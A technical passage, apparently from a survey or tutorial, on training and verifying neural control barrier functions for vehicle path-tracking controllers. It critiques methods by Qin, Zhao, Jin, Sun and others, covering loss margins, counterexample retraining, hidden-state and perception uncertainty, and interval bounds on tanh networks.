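*Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao et al.) uses a similar loss with small margins. In that paper B is positive on unsafe states, but the signs here are flipped to match Qin and colleagues. Instead of the γ inequality, the loss requires B to rise only at samples where B is within a small distance of zero, since a sample almost never lies exactly on the boundary. With a margin of 0.01, for example, B must rise at a rate of at least 0.01 at those samples, which excludes the function that is zero everywhere.

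A fixed margin also has a weakness, because a network can meet it by scaling up B. For their harder examples, Zhao and co-authors add a term that divides the Lie derivative by the lengths of the gradient and the velocity. This gives the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which does not depend on the scale of B. They want the angle to be well below 90 degrees so that small errors in the gradient during verification cannot change the sign of the Lie derivative.

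The order of averaging and clipping also matters. *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) starts from a loss that takes the largest violation anywhere in each region. This loss is zero only for a valid function, but each evaluation requires a search over the whole region. The paper therefore replaces the largest value with an average over samples, and clips the average at zero instead of clipping each sample. If B is 1, 1 and −1 at three states that should be safe, the average is positive, so this formula gives no penalty for the violation at the third state. Qin and colleagues' formula, which clips each sample, gives 1/3. Jin, Wang and colleagues' printed formula also lacks a minus sign in the term for unsafe states, so it pushes B the wrong way there.

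### The rate of change from two consecutive states

The third term needs the Lie derivative, which depends on the vehicle's equations. Qin and colleagues avoid the equations by taking two consecutive states from a drive, s and s', and computing

L_f B(s) ≈ (B(s') − B(s)) / Δt

where Δt is the time between them. This needs only two outputs of the network. The controller's effect is already included, because s' is where the vehicle went under its commands. For the same reason, the drives have to come from the finished controller. Soft Actor-Critic varies its actions at random while it learns, and transitions from that phase would describe a different closed loop.

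Suppose B falls from 0.10 to 0.09 in 0.05 s. The estimated Lie derivative is −0.01/0.05 = −0.2 per second. With γ = 1, B may fall at up to 0.10 per second at this state, so the transition adds a penalty of 0.10. With γ = 3, B may fall at up to 0.30 per second, so there is no penalty. If B keeps falling at 0.2 per second, penalties under γ = 3 begin once B is below about 0.067. A larger γ thus confines the condition's effect to a thinner layer next to the boundary. This rules out fewer valid functions, but it also leaves fewer samples for checking whether B stops falling in time.

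With a finite time step, γ also has an upper limit. The third term is zero when B(s') ≥ (1 − γΔt)B(s). For Δt = 0.05 s and γ = 3, B must keep at least 85% of its value over each step. If γ exceeds 20 at this time step, the factor 1 − γΔt is negative, and B can fall below zero within one step without any penalty from this term.

The estimate is the average rate of change of B over the step, but the barrier condition applies to the rate at the start of the step. At 20 m/s, the speed in the TORCS experiment, a vehicle travels one metre in 0.05 s. If B is falling at 0.1 per second at the start of a 0.05 s step and its rate of change increases by 6 per second every second, the average rate is +0.05 per second, so the estimate has the wrong sign. Shorter steps reduce this error but amplify noise. An error of 0.001 in each value of B can shift the estimated rate by 0.04 per second when Δt is 0.05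 s, and by 0.4 per second when Δt is 0.005 s.

### Why zero loss is not a proof

Even with exact derivatives and no penalty at any sample, the conditions can fail between samples. As with Lindemann and colleagues' sampled layer, a proof needs every sample to satisfy the conditions by a margin at least as large as the maximum change in the tested quantity between any state and its nearest sample. Zero loss doesn't guarantee such a margin, so it doesn't prove that the conditions hold at any other state, however close to a sample.

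In Zhao and co-authors' path-tracking example, the grid had about 65,000 points for two state components. The first network they trained reached zero loss, but their solver could not verify it. The function may still have been valid, because the solver uses approximations that can be too coarse to confirm a true condition. They then raised the margin on the Lie derivative from zero to 0.01 and trained further, and the solver verified the result.

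Jin and colleagues use the margin argument to verify their conditions. They test each condition at 500 points and accept it if it holds with a margin of 0.0001. In their vehicle example, d and θ each range from −0.8 to 0.8, so with 500 evenly spaced points some states are about 0.05 from the nearest one. The margin covers these gaps only if the tested quantity changes by no more than 0.002 per unit of distance, which is a very low limit for a vehicle with a speed of 6. In their drone example, the state has six components, so a grid of 500 points has fewer than three values per component. Proving that these controllers are safe would require a finer grid or a larger margin.

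Averaging also gives violations near the boundary little weight in the loss. Qin and colleagues used 20,000 safe samples for the dynamic model, so one sample that violates the inequality by 0.1 adds only 0.000005 to the average. Most samples lie well inside the safe set, where the condition is easy to meet, and training can therefore reach a very low loss while B still has the wrong slope along part of the set's boundary.

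### Retraining on counterexamples

Qin and colleagues therefore alternate between training and checking:

1. Train the network until the loss stops falling.
2. Check small cells of states all along the boundary.
3. Collect the counterexamples, the states near the boundary where the Lie derivative is negative.
4. Label each counterexample safe or unsafe by a majority vote of its nearest neighbours, much as for the original samples.
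5. Add these states to the training data and train again.
6. Stop when newly added states no longer reduce the violations.

Training ran for 50 to nearly 600 rounds in the three simulations, and the average round took about a minute or less in each.

In step 4, the label moves the boundary away from the counterexample but leaves the motion there unchanged, because the controller stays the same. If the vote is "safe", the first penalty raises B at that state and the boundary moves outwards. If the vote is "unsafe", the second penalty lowers B there and the boundary moves inwards. In both cases the state is no longer on the boundary, where the requirement is strictest. Inside the safe set, B is allowed to fall a little, and outside it the loss has no term for motion.

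Suppose that training has produced B = 0.25 − d² − θ²/4 for the vehicle in the worked example. All states with B ≥ 0 lie within 0.5 m of the path, as required. At d = 0.45 and θ = 0.44, B is almost exactly zero and its Lie derivative is about −0.09 per second, so this state is a counterexample. From there the vehicle swings out to about 0.54 m before it returns. If most of the neighbours that vote on this state are unsafe, the boundary moves inwards and the new set correctly excludes it. If most of them are safe, perhaps because some recorded drives started with large errors, the boundary moves outwards until it encloses the state. The set may then be forward invariant, but only because it also includes the states beyond 0.5 m that the vehicle passes through.

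The final certificate therefore applies to whatever set the loop ended with. If an engineer declares a safe region in advance, a violation shows that this controller and this function do not establish the claim, whereas the loop responds to a violation by changing the claim. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out which set the controller keeps the vehicle in, and Qin and colleagues describe their aim similarly, as characterising the forward invariant set. But a larger certified share after retraining doesn't mean that the vehicle has become safer, because the loop doesn't change the controller.

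No theorem guarantees that the loop ends with a good barrier function. Qin and colleagues say that it may not converge unless the controller is already close to safe, and they assume that a network of the chosen form can represent the barrier function. Even when both conditions hold, training can settle on a poor function. Moving the boundary away from one counterexample can create another elsewhere, so the number of violations need not decrease from round to round. The loop stops when progress ends, even if many violations remain.

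Dawson and colleagues' survey describes an older method whose failures are easier to interpret. The engineer chooses a family of functions, such as polynomials up to a certain degree, and finds the coefficients by linear programming at sampled states. A solver searches for violations, and each one becomes a constraint on later candidates. If no coefficients satisfy all the constraints, the engineer knows that the family is unsuitable. Qin and colleagues' loop cannot establish this, because the labels change with the candidate and a network that fails to fit them may only need more training.

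### Training the controller as well

Training can only move the boundary if the controller is fixed. When the controller is trained at the same time, training can also change what the vehicle does at a counterexample. In the worked example with a free turning rate u, the Lie derivative was −(6d + 2θ) sin θ − 2(d + θ)u. At d = 0.35 and θ = 0.15, turning 0.1 rad/s further to the right raises it by 0.1 per second. Joint training computes how each of the controller's weights affects the Lie derivative and adjusts those weights together with the weights of B.

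Training the barrier network requires information about how the vehicle's motion responds to a change in the command, which normally comes from the vehicle's equations. Two consecutive states from a black-box simulator show where the vehicle went, but not where it would have gone with slightly more steering.

Zhao and co-authors applied joint training to a car that moves at a constant speed of 1 along a straight path. The car starts within 1 unit of the path and must stay within 5. A controller with 5 hidden units and a barrier function with 10 were enough, and training took 26 seconds on average over five runs. They sampled states from regions declared in advance and calculated the car's motion from its equations, so they needed no recorded drives.

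The first verified controller stayed within the limit but followed the path badly, with a large, persistent distance error. This is consistent with the loss, which had no tracking term. A larger safety margin reduced the error, but it still settled above 0.5. The controller tracked well only after Zhao and co-authors added loss terms that keep the car from coming to rest relative to the path unless the error is near zero.

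Jin and colleagues address tracking from the start by training the controller and the barrier together with a third function, which resembles a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases until the system reaches its goal. In a test without the barrier, four of five simulated cart-and-pole trajectories entered the unsafe region on their way to the goal. With the barrier, the trajectories from the same starting states avoided it.

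Their path-tracking vehicle follows a circle of radius 1 with a linear steering rule, −0.37d − 1.78θ. They report that every simulated trajectory avoided the unsafe region and reached the goal, a small area close to the path. The printed values are inconsistent with this result. At d = θ = 0 the rule gives a steering angle of zero, but a vehicle with their wheelbase of 1 needs 45 degrees to follow this circle. Under their equations, the vehicle can settle only at about 1.2 units from the path, beyond the 0.8 that the test covers. A constant steering term may be missing from the printed rule, or the simulated path may have been less curved.

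In *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) fix the safe set in advance as a polytope, a region with flat faces, instead of training a barrier network. They then train the controller until the set is forward invariant. The faces cannot all be parallel to the axes. For a vehicle with position p and velocity v, the box in which both lie between −1 and 1 is not invariant under any controller, because at p = 1 and v = 1 the position is still increasing. Adding the limits −1 ≤ p + v ≤ 1 cuts off this corner, so the velocity on the face p = 1 is zero or negative and the vehicle cannot leave through that face.

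For each face of the set's boundary, the method calculates a guaranteed bound on the motion across it, covering every state on the face, every output the controller can give there, and every disturbance in a stated range. If the bounds for all the faces rule out outward motion, the set is forward invariant by Nagumo's theorem. The training loss penalises bounds that allow outward motion. When this part of the loss reaches zero, the set is certified, whereas zero loss at sampled states would leave the states between them unchecked.

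The number of bounds grows with the number of faces, so the method can handle many state components. The largest test, a platoon of 28 vehicles with 56 components, took about 25 minutes including setup. Each vehicle has only a position and a velocity and accelerates on command, with a limit on the acceleration and a disturbance of up to 10%. The model omits steering and tires, so the test shows how the method scales with the number of vehicles more than how well it works with difficult dynamics.

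The certified sets can also be small. On a Segway model with three state components, Harapanahalli and Coogan's method took two and a half minutes to train, compared with 46 minutes for FI-ODE, an earlier method that checks samples along the boundary. But the certified set had only about 1% of the volume of FI-ODE's. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect this is because FI-ODE can shape its set during training, while their polytope stays fixed.

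There is some evidence that joint training can enlarge the certified set. In 2019 work cited by Dawson and colleagues, Chang, Roohi and Gao trained controllers together with Lyapunov functions. They certified a larger region from which the system returns to its target than when they trained only the Lyapunov function and kept a fixed linear controller. That controller was a standard design, chosen without regard to the certificate, so the comparison doesn't show how much a well-trained neural controller would gain from joint training.

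Training the barrier network jointly with an existing controller replaces that controller with a new one. The new controller may collect less reward, and evidence from earlier test drives no longer applies to it. Joint training also can't show whether the original controller was safe. Someone assessing a finished vehicle needs to know this, so they have to keep the controller fixed, even if the resulting barrier function has violations that a small change in steering would remove.

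Some methods retrain the controller but limit how much it changes. Dawson and colleagues describe adding a penalty for deviating from an existing controller, and Harapanahalli and Coogan did this for the Segway by training the network to imitate a standard linear controller. Qin and colleagues instead trained a controller with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and fitted a barrier function after 150 updates. From then on, they started some simulated drives from states on the safety boundary, where the controller most needed practice. The reward curve was better than with ordinary PPO, but the barrier function fitted at update 150 was not a certificate for the final controller.

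## Barrier functions that see only part of the vehicle's state

Of the three barrier functions that Qin and colleagues trained, only the one for the kinematic model receives the vehicle's full state. For the dynamic model and for TORCS, the barrier function B depends only on the distance error d and the angle error θ. In the dynamic model, the observation is (d, θ), and the hidden state consists of the forward speed, lateral speed and yaw rate, which still affect how d and θ change.

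Qin and colleagues chose to leave some state components out of the barrier function B to keep the problem small. In their simulations, the controller still uses the full state. On a real vehicle, the sensors may not measure the full state, and then the controller has to work without it too. An estimation error can then cause a wrong steering command as well as a wrong value of B, so the closed loop differs from the one in simulation.

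### Reasons for leaving components out

One reason is that non-convex safe regions are hard to fit. A vehicle that enters a sharp bend at high speed has to slow down, and Qin and colleagues found that the states it passes through form a non-convex region in the space of d, θ and speed.

A calculation like the one for the lane edge shows how such shapes arise. Suppose a vehicle is in the middle of a straight lane, 0.5 m from each edge, and its sideways acceleration is limited to 8 m/s². At 10 m/s, pointing outwards by 0.28 radians, it needs 0.49 m to turn parallel to the lane. At 30 m/s and 0.09 radians it needs 0.46 m, so both states are safe. Halfway between them, at 20 m/s and 0.185 radians, it needs 0.85 m and leaves the lane. The safe region is therefore not convex, although at any single speed the safe combinations of d and θ form a convex region.

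The other reason is the amount of computation the check needs, because it divides the state space into a grid of cells. In two dimensions, Qin and colleagues used 22,500 cells, or 150 per axis. The grid for the three components of the kinematic model had 742,500 cells, which was still manageable. At 150 cells per axis, all five dimensions of the dynamic model would take 150⁵ cells, about 76 billion. At one microsecond per cell, going through them once would take 21 hours, and training needs hundreds of rounds. Only the cells that the safety boundary crosses need the full check, but in five dimensions there would be roughly 150⁴ of these, or 500 million. A grid with 10 cells per axis has only 100,000 cells, but each is 15 times as wide, and the Lie derivative can vary so much within a cell that the check is unlikely to give a useful bound.

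### Borrowing the hidden state from a record

Recorded drives cause no difficulty for a barrier with two inputs. The rate of change computed from two consecutive observations already reflects whatever speed and yaw rate the vehicle had at that moment. The difficulty is with observations on the safety boundary that no drive recorded. The simulator needs a full state to start from, and the observation supplies only two of its five components. Qin and colleagues fill in the rest as follows:

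1. Store the full state that belongs to each recorded observation.
2. For an observation on the boundary, find the nearest recorded observation.
3. Take the full state of that record and overwrite its d and θ with the values from the boundary.
4. Start the simulator from this combined state, let the controller drive for one step, and compute how much B changes.

Suppose the boundary observation is d = 0.40 and θ = 0.05, and the nearest record has d = 0.38, θ = 0.06, a forward speed of 9.6 m/s, a lateral speed of −0.1 m/s and a yaw rate of −0.3 rad/s. The simulator then starts from d = 0.40 and θ = 0.05 with the record's speeds and yaw rate. As with rollouts, TORCS does not allow this.

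The method treats the hidden state as a function of the observation, at least near the boundary. If vehicles with the same d and θ can have different yaw rates, the method tests only one of those rates. It also needs a nearby record, but records are sparse near the boundary, which runs along the edge of the data. As with the neighbour vote, which record is nearest depends on how many metres count as one radian. The vehicle may also never reach the combined state, because the state's angle and lateral speed come from different moments. A violation found there may be spurious, and a pass may miss a real violation.

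### A hidden yaw rate in the worked example

In the worked example the controller set the turning rate directly, as θ' = −d − 2θ. A real vehicle has yaw inertia, so its yaw rate r takes time to follow the steering. Let r be a third component of the state, hidden from B:

d' = sin θ,  θ' = r

With B = 0.5 − (3d² + 2dθ + θ²) as before, the Lie derivative is the earlier one for a free turning rate, with r in place of u:

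B' = −(6d + 2θ) sin θ − 2(d + θ)r

At d = 0.408 and θ = 0, the vehicle is on the safety boundary and parallel to the path, and B' = −0.816r. If the nearest record has r = −0.408, the value the original steering rule gives at this point, then B' is +0.333 and the state passes. But a vehicle can reach the same d and θ with r = +0.2, for instance when it has just come out of a left-hand bend of radius 5 m at 1 m/s and is still turning left. Then B' is −0.163 and the vehicle crosses the boundary.

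No controller can prevent this crossing once the vehicle is there, because B' depends on r and steering changes r only gradually. The only remedies are to keep the vehicle from reaching this point with a positive yaw rate, or to use a barrier function that takes r as an input and can classify the two situations differently.

How far the vehicle then goes depends on how fast the yaw rate responds. Suppose the yaw rate r approaches the value set by the steering rule with a lag τ, so that r' = (−d − 2θ − r)/τ. With a lag of 0.2 s, B falls only to about −0.007 and the vehicle stays within 0.41 m of the path before it returns. This particular crossing is harmless, but the certificate was supposed to show that no crossing occurs, and it gives no information about what happens after one.

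### The condition for a sound proof

For a barrier function of the observation alone, the third condition has to hold for every hidden state that can occur. Write o for the observation, h for the hidden state, and H(o) for the set of hidden states that can occur together with o. Wherever B(o) = 0, the proof needs

Σ (∂B/∂o_i) · f_i(o, h, g(o, h)) > 0 for every h in H(o)

The sum includes only the components of the observation, because B does not depend on the others. The earlier argument about the last moment at which B = 0 still applies, whatever the hidden state is at that moment. If the inequality has the wrong sign for even one h in H(o), some trajectory crosses the boundary.

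The hard part is finding H(o). Recorded drives show some of its members but can't rule out others. Including every yaw rate the vehicle can physically reach would be sound, but the resulting condition is usually too strict to satisfy. In the example, a large enough r of the right sign makes B' negative at every boundary point except the two where d + θ = 0.

A usable H(o) therefore needs a proof of its own that the hidden state stays within certain limits. The example is simple enough to do this by hand. Let e be the difference between the actual yaw rate and the one the steering rule calls for, so that r = −d − 2θ + e. The Lie derivative is then its old value minus 2(d + θ)e, and it is positive on the whole boundary as long as |e| is at most 0.28 rad/s. The remaining task is to show that |e| stays below that limit. With the lag described above,

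e' = −e/τ + sin θ + 2r

While B ≥ 0 and |e| ≤ 0.28, the sum of the last two terms never exceeds 2.9 in magnitude. If the lag τ is 0.09 s, the first term has magnitude 3.1 at |e| = 0.28 and pulls e back towards zero. So the states with B ≥ 0 and |e| ≤ 0.28 form a forward invariant set in all three dimensions. The state with r = +0.2, d = 0.408 and θ = 0 lies outside this set because it has e = 0.61. The same argument fails if τ is 0.2 s.

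The two-input function gives a valid proof only if the hidden state is also limited, and that limit depends on how quickly the vehicle responds. Qin and colleagues found positive Lie derivatives along 86% of the boundary for the dynamic model and 91% for TORCS, but they don't prove such a limit, so these results depend on the hidden values used in the check.

### Whether hidden values vary little near the boundary

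Qin and colleagues defend the method by reporting that, in their data, the forward speed, lateral speed and yaw rate vary only within a very small range when the distance and angle errors are large. If so, H(o) is small near the boundary, and any one of its members represents the rest reasonably well.

There is a geometric reason to expect something like this. If the set of visited states is pictured as a round solid body and the two-dimensional safe region as its shadow, each point on the shadow's outline comes from a single point of the body and so has only one hidden value. But the range of hidden values is already considerable a short distance inside the outline. For a ball, it is 14% of its full width at 99% of the radius and 31% at 95%. Retraining also moves parts of the boundary inwards, towards observations with a wider range of hidden values. The argument assumes a convex body, whereas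 Qin and colleagues dropped the extra components partly because the set of visited states was strongly non-convex.

Sparse data can also make a range look small. Three values drawn at random from a uniform range cover only half of it on average. Qin and colleagues give no figures for the ranges or the number of records behind them, so it's hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the vehicle rather than the sampling.

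Whether a range is small enough depends on how the hidden values affect B'. In the dynamic model on a straight road, d' equals the lateral speed and θ' equals the yaw rate at the point where the boundary crosses θ = 0, so the sign of B' there depends entirely on hidden components. At this experiment's target forward speed of 10 m/s, a lateral speed of 0.2 m/s moves the vehicle sideways as fast as an angle error of about one degree. A range of ±0.2 m/s may therefore look small in a plot and still include values that move the vehicle outwards.

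B does not receive the curvature κ either, so a set H(o) estimated from one track may be too small for a track with tighter bends.

Forward speed is the least problematic of the hidden components because the controller holds it near a target. The two-input barrier is then effectively a slice through the full safe region at roughly that speed. But the vehicle slows down for sharp bends, which are the hardest parts to drive, so the slice is least accurate there.

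A simple test of the claim would be to take the hidden states from the ten nearest records instead of one, compute B' for each, and keep the lowest value. If the hidden values vary little, the results should barely change. This would not be a proof, since all ten records could miss the same dangerous state, but it would reveal cases like the hidden yaw rate whenever the records contain both signs of r.

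### The worst case over states consistent with an image

If the sensors cause the missing information, borrowing a value from a record no longer makes sense, because the vehicle has to act on what it measures now. *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (Sun, Musavi and colleagues, 2022) starts from a perception module, such as a network that finds lane markings in a camera image. The module turns the true state into a perceived state, with errors that can be large and depend on where the vehicle is. Two different true states may produce the same perceived state.

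Sun and colleagues collect pairs of true and perceived states and fit a Gaussian process to them, a statistical model that predicts a quantity and its uncertainty. Given a new perceived state, the model returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with 95% probability. The controller steers as if the vehicle were at the centre of the ellipsoid, and the resulting command must satisfy the barrier condition, B' ≥ −γB, for every state in the ellipsoid. If the ellipsoids always contain the true state, the safe set is forward invariant.

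In the worked example, suppose d = 0.408 and θ = 0 are known exactly, and the yaw rate r is estimated at −0.408 rad/s. With an uncertainty of ±0.1 rad/s, the worst case is r = −0.308, where B' is still +0.25. With an uncertainty of ±0.5 rad/s, the worst case is r = +0.092, where B' is −0.08 and the condition fails. The estimate alone may cause this failure, in which case retraining B is the wrong response.

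Sun and colleagues handle this by collecting more data where the condition fails. They run the perception module on nearby states, refit the Gaussian process, and train again, for up to six rounds. They sample little far from the boundary, where a rough estimate is enough. They train the controller and the barrier together, so the method produces a new controller instead of assessing an existing one. If violations remain at the end, the method returns a list of the perceived states responsible, which shows the engineer where the perception module needs work.

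Sun and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems. In a simple car model, the perceived heading had an artificial error of up to one radian that depended on position. In a cart-and-pole model, both perceived velocities had similar errors. The third system was a vehicle keeping its lane in CARLA at constant speed, using a camera and a neural lane detector. They started each system from states where it would leave the safe set within one second without control input, and counted how many ten-second runs left the set. When the controller treated the perceived state as the true one, 58% of runs failed in the car model, 85% in the cart-and-pole model and 61% in CARLA. They report that controllers using the Gaussian process were robust to the errors. For the same number of samples, collecting data around the failures gave fewer unsafe runs than collecting it uniformly.

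The 95% probability applies to each state separately and not to a whole drive, a limitation the paper acknowledges. If the errors at different moments were independent, a ten-second drive with 20 estimates a second would have about a 0.004% chance that all 200 ellipsoids contained the true state. Real perception errors are correlated, so this figure is too pessimistic, but the method gives no other figure for the whole drive. An ellipsoid that misses the true state also doesn't necessarily lead to a failure. Training tests the worst case at only 32 sampled states per ellipsoid, for 10,000 perceived states, so the condition remains unproved between the samples.

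### Observers with guaranteed error bounds

An observer runs a model of the vehicle alongside the vehicle and corrects the model with each measurement. It can estimate parts of the state that no sensor measures, such as speed from a series of position measurements. If the measurement noise has a known limit, one can often calculate a deterministic limit on the estimation error that holds at all times.

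*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) combines such an observer with a backup controller, a simple control rule known to keep the system inside a small safe region. For a car, the rule might be to slow down and hold the lane. At every moment, the method predicts from the current estimate where the backup controller would take the system over the next T seconds. It puts a tube around this prediction, wide enough to contain the true trajectory. If the whole tube is safe and ends inside the small region, the true state is safe. The usual small optimisation then corrects the main controller's commands so that this remains true. If the optimisation has no solution, the backup controller takes over.

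The guarantee holds for all time and respects the limits on steering and acceleration. It requires exact knowledge of the system's equations, no outside disturbance, a valid bound on the estimation error, and a backup controller that works despite that error. The guarantee comes from the backup controller and the commands that replace unsafe ones, so the main controller can be anything, including a neural network. It therefore doesn't show that the main controller is safe by itself.

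The width of the tube determines whether the method is practical. In the general version, the estimation error is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the prediction time, as in the earlier comparison of neighbouring trajectories. With a growth constant of 2 per second and a two-second prediction, the factor is 55, so an error of 5 cm becomes 2.7 m, which is more room than an ordinary lane has. Van Wijk and colleagues give tighter formulas for special cases. For linear systems, they calculate the growth exactly. If the backup controller draws neighbouring trajectories together, another of their formulas uses this, and the tube need not grow exponentially.

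In their first test, a point moves along a line and must stay within 2 units of the origin. The observer measures its position with an error of at most 0.02 and infers its velocity, and the initial estimate may be off by 0.2. Over the two-second prediction, the exact formula widens the tube to 0.48, whereas the general one would widen it to about 1.5, most of the available room. The point stayed within its limits although the main controller was pushing it back and forth at full force. The simulation left out one term of the condition for simplicity, so it did not fully implement the proved method.

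In the second test, a spacecraft had to keep its total rotation rate below a limit while estimating its rotation from noisy gyroscopes. The spacecraft exceeded the limit under the standard backup method, which treats the estimate as the true state, but not under the new method. Both tests use low-dimensional systems with known equations. A car with tire slip would need an observer that estimates lateral speed with a proven error bound, and the tire forces in its equations are only approximately known.

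### Error bounds from calibration drives

When a limit on the estimation error cannot be calculated, it can be estimated from data. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, use conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a bound for the next case without assuming a particular distribution. They run M calibration drives in which the true state is available and record the largest estimation error in each. For a 95% guarantee, they sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.95(M + 1), rounded up. With 500 drives, this is the 476th smallest. The largest error in a new drive stays at or below this value with a probability of at least 95%.

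Each drive contributes only its largest error, so the bound covers a whole drive at once, unlike the ellipsoids of Sun and colleagues. The bound applies at the moments when the errors were recorded, and a separate limit on how fast the error can grow covers the time in between.

Jahanshahi and Chen then enlarge every obstacle by the error bound and use reachability analysis to compute a barrier function for the estimated state on a grid. While the system runs, a filter adjusts its commands to satisfy the barrier condition. The true state then avoids the obstacles for a fixed length of time with a probability of at least 95%. The computation requires known equations, and the grid grows rapidly with the number of state components.

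The main assumption is that the calibration drives and the new drive are exchangeable, meaning that the new one could not be picked out if all of them were shuffled together. A change of road, weather or controller can break this assumption. The filter depends on the error bound, and the bound depends on drives made with the filter, so Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the bound settles. The guarantee is also an average over drives, so a vehicle that fails in 5% of drives satisfies it even if all the failures happen in the same bend.

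Their test system is a point moving in a plane among round obstacles of radius 2. It measures its position with an error of up to 0.1 in each direction and has to infer its velocity. The 500 calibration drives gave an error bound of 0.074, and the method then had to keep the point safe for five seconds. In the run they describe, the point passed between two enlarged obstacles and reached its goal. They report an observed safety rate above 95% but don't give the number of test runs.

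The test also shows how much the calibrated bound depends on exchangeability. A disturbance can accelerate the point by up to 0.1 in each direction, and in the calibration drives it varied at random. Because the observer does not correct its velocity estimate, a steady push of 0.1, such as a constant side wind, would produce a velocity error of 0.5 after five seconds, nearly seven times the calibrated bound. This push is within the stated limits, but drives with it are not exchangeable with the calibration drives. The printed limit on error growth, 0.0146 per second, is also too low, because a disturbance of 0.1 alone changes the error faster than that. Correcting this limit would change the bound only slightly, since the recorded moments are only 0.02 s apart.

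### When the surroundings are hidden

A vehicle may measure its own speed and yaw rate well but lack information about what is ahead. *ORN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2025) addresses this case for robots that drive among previously unseen obstacles. It assumes that the robot's own state is fully known and that the obstacles do not move. The observation is a 6 m by 6 m local map, centred on the robot, that marks occupied places.

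Each new map requires a new barrier function, and training one on the spot would take too long. Derajić and colleagues therefore use two networks. A large one reads the map and outputs the weights of a small one, and the small one then serves as part of the barrier function until the next map arrives. The small network's output, which is never negative, is subtracted from the distance to the nearest obstacle:

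B(x) = distance to the nearest obstacle − correction(x)

The correction accounts for the robot's motion. A robot 1 m from a wall is safe driving parallel to the wall but may be in danger driving straight at it. Since the correction can only lower B, no state inside an observed obstacle can count as safe, however badly the network has learned. This is the only guarantee, because whether the robot can stay in the predicted safe set depends on the correction's accuracy, which is not proved.

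The training examples come from reachability analysis of many maps. For a ground robot with three state components, the analysis used a grid of 300,000 points and took a little over an hour for 20,000 maps, most of them rotated or mirrored copies of 2,500 originals. For a quadcopter with four state components, it used a grid of 2.56 million points and took 16 hours for 16,000 maps.

Danger arises when a new map reveals an obstacle. The ground robot drives at a constant 1 m/s and can turn at up to 0.5 rad/s, so its tightest circle has a radius of 2 m, and it needs at least that distance to turn away from a long wall directly ahead. The map reaches 3 m ahead and is updated 20 times a second. The robot moves 5 cm between updates, so it detects such a wall in time. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop, so its map would have to reach further than 25 m. An obstacle that appears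 from behind a corner can be closer than the edge of the map, and the method does not cover this case.

In 100 simulated warehouse drives per setting, the ground robot reached its goal without a collision more often with the learned barrier than with three planners based on model-predictive control. The quadcopter, trained among cylinders of one size and tested among cylinders of several sizes, did better with the learned barrier than with a hand-tuned one, but did not succeed every time. On a real ground robot, the learned barrier succeeded in all 10 runs, while the three planners succeeded in 2, 4 and 7. Ten successes in 10 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. A simpler version, in which the network outputs the whole barrier function and nothing prevents it from marking an obstacle as safe, also succeeded in all 10 runs, so the hardware test does not show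 a benefit from the guarantee. In some runs, measurement noise and differences between the robot and its model made B fall slightly below zero, but a small buffer around the obstacles prevented collisions.

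## Checking the barrier when the vehicle's equations are known

When the vehicle's equations are known, a program can check the states between the training samples by computing bounds on the Lie derivative that hold over a whole box of states. If the lower bound is positive, every state in the box meets the third barrier condition.

### Checking one cell

Qin and colleagues lay a grid over the state space and treat each cell as follows:

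1. Bound B from below and above over the cell. If both bounds have the same sign, the safety boundary does not pass through the cell, and the cell needs no further check.
2. Otherwise, bound each slope of B and the rate of change of each state component.
3. Multiply each slope's range by the range of the matching rate, and add the results to get a range for the Lie derivative.
4. Accept the cell if the lower end of this range is positive.

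The product of two ranges runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their endpoints. If every cell that might contain B = 0 passes, the third condition holds on the whole boundary. The check is stricter than the condition because the Lie derivative has to be positive throughout each of these cells, not only where B = 0. This means the program doesn't have to locate the boundary within a cell.

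The first two conditions involve only B, so bounds on B are enough to check them. For example, the safe set lies inside the lane if the upper bound on B is negative in every cell outside the lane. The grid must also surround the safe set. If B is still positive at the highest speed on the grid, the vehicle can accelerate past that speed into states the check did not cover.

### Bounds on the slopes of a tanh network

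In a network with one layer of tanh units, unit j contributes w_j a_ji (1 − tanh²(z_j)) to the slope in x_i, where z_j = a_j · x + b_j is the unit's input.

Take a cell with centre s and half-width h, so that no component differs from its value at s by more than h. The input z_j of each unit then stays within

r_j = h · Σ |a_jk|

of its value at the centre, where the sum runs over the state components k. This is a case of Hölder's inequality, which Qin and colleagues use for the same purpose.

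The function 1 − tanh²(z) peaks at 1 when z = 0 and falls on both sides. Its lowest value over the range of z_j, p_j, is therefore at one end of the range. Its highest value, q_j, is 1 if the range includes zero and is otherwise at the other end. Writing c_j for w_j a_ji, each unit contributes between c_j p_j and c_j q_j to the slope if c_j is positive, and between c_j q_j and c_j p_j if c_j is negative. Summing the lower and upper ends separately over all units gives lower and upper bounds on the slope.

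For example, a unit with a = (2, 1), b = −0.9 and w = −1.5 has z = −0.084 at the centre of a cell located at d = 0.408 and θ = 0. With h = 0.02, z can move by 0.06 either way, and the unit contributes between −3.00 and −2.94 to the slope in d. With h = 0.1, z can move by 0.3 either way, so its range includes the peak and the contribution is between −3.00 and −2.60.

Adding the worst values of all 256 units gives a bound wider than the true range, because the units can rarely all reach those values at the same state. But the bound's width shrinks at least in proportion to h, because 1 − tanh² changes by at most 0.77 per unit of z. The bound can therefore be made as tight as needed by using small enough cells. For networks with more layers, Qin and colleagues repeat the calculation layer by layer.

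The rates of change need ranges too. In the kinematic model, this requires ranges for sines, cosines and a tangent, which are easy to calculate, and for the controller's output. For a ReLU controller, each unit's input range follows from the ranges of the previous layer, and the unit replaces the negative part of that range with zero. Over two layers of 128 units, these ranges can become very wide. Qin and colleagues avoid this step by estimating the motion around each cell from simulator samples, which introduces other errors.

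### A cell that passes and a false alarm

In the worked example, the slopes of B are −(6d + 2θ) and −(2d + 2θ), and the rates of change are d' = sin θ and θ' = −d − 2θ. Both slopes and θ' are linear, so their ranges over a cell are exact. For the cell centred at d = 0.408 and θ = 0, which the boundary crosses, the ranges are:

| | Half-width 0.02 | Half-width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in d | −2.61 to −2.29 | −3.25 to −1.65 |
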